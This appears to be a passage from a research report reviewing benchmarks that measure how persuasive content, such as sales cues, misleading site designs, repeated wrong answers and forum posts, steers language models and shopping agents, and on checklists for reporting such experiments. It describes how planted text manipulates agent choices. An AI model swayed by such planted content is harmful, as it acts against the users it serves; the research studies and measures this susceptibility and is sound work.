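Several benchmarks already measure how content influences models. *MillStone* covers 107 debates from Britannica's ProCon website, with up to 105,930 prompts per model. Its score includes a shift only when a model's most common answer changes, so a fall in support from 95% to 55% does not affect the score.

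Cherep and colleagues' ABxLab alters web pages before a shopping agent sees them, for instance by adding "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also made the same kinds of choices, which provides a human comparison that the supplier design lacks. Such cues changed people's choices by 9.9 points, while the agents' responses to cues, prices, ratings and order reached more than 90 points. *SusBench* (2025) tests agents on 55 live websites with dark patterns (interface designs that mislead users).

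| Study | What the agent or model encounters | Amount of persuasive content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Shmatikov | Arguments on public debates | None, balanced, 3 to 1, or one-sided | Stated position |
| Cherep and colleagues | Sales cues on product pages | Present or absent | Product added to cart |
| Allouah and colleagues | Product listings with varied positions, prices and labels | Labels present or absent | Product chosen |
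| *SusBench* | Misleading website designs | Added to each of 313 tasks | Actions on the site |
| Naphade | Web documents | Up to 10 documents | Yes-or-no answer |
| Hu and Qu | Repeated wrong answers | 1, 2, 3 or 6 lines | Answer to a question |
| Zheng and colleagues | Irrelevant product reviews | One set of three reviews | Product chosen |
| Supplier design | Forum posts | 0, 1, 3, 10 or 30 posts | Statement, order, later task and new session |

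Naphade and Hu and Qu come closest to a dose-response curve, but they measure answers rather than actions. The shopping studies measure actions but don't vary the amount of persuasive text in steps. The supplier design does both and adds the later session, but it covers only one kind of decision.

### Report the experiment

GUIDE-LLM is probably the best general checklist for publishing such an experiment. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) present it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They surveyed 68 experts in one round and 80 in the next, and kept the 14 items that more than two-thirds supported. These include the exact model version, settings, number of runs, prompts and whether the model had persistent memory. Checking whether the results hold for other models is only optional, as is addressing the risk that the test material was in a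 model's training data.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version of the checklist, which states, for example, that requests shared no conversation history.

Other standards have similar gaps for agents. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) followed two medical reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, and found that neither has a dedicated item for the software around an agent or for automated judges. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has a checklist modeled on CONSORT, the standard for clinical trials, and marks some items as specific to agents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* adds a preregistration template and encourages other teams to repeat the test on later models.

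GUIDE-LLM has no specific items for the dose, the comparison text or the exposure log, so a report on the supplier experiment should also include all 3,600 posts, the text that entered each context, the results for every task and dose, and the number of failed runs. Another team could then rerun the experiment on a new model or check whether a few unusual posts produced the whole effect.
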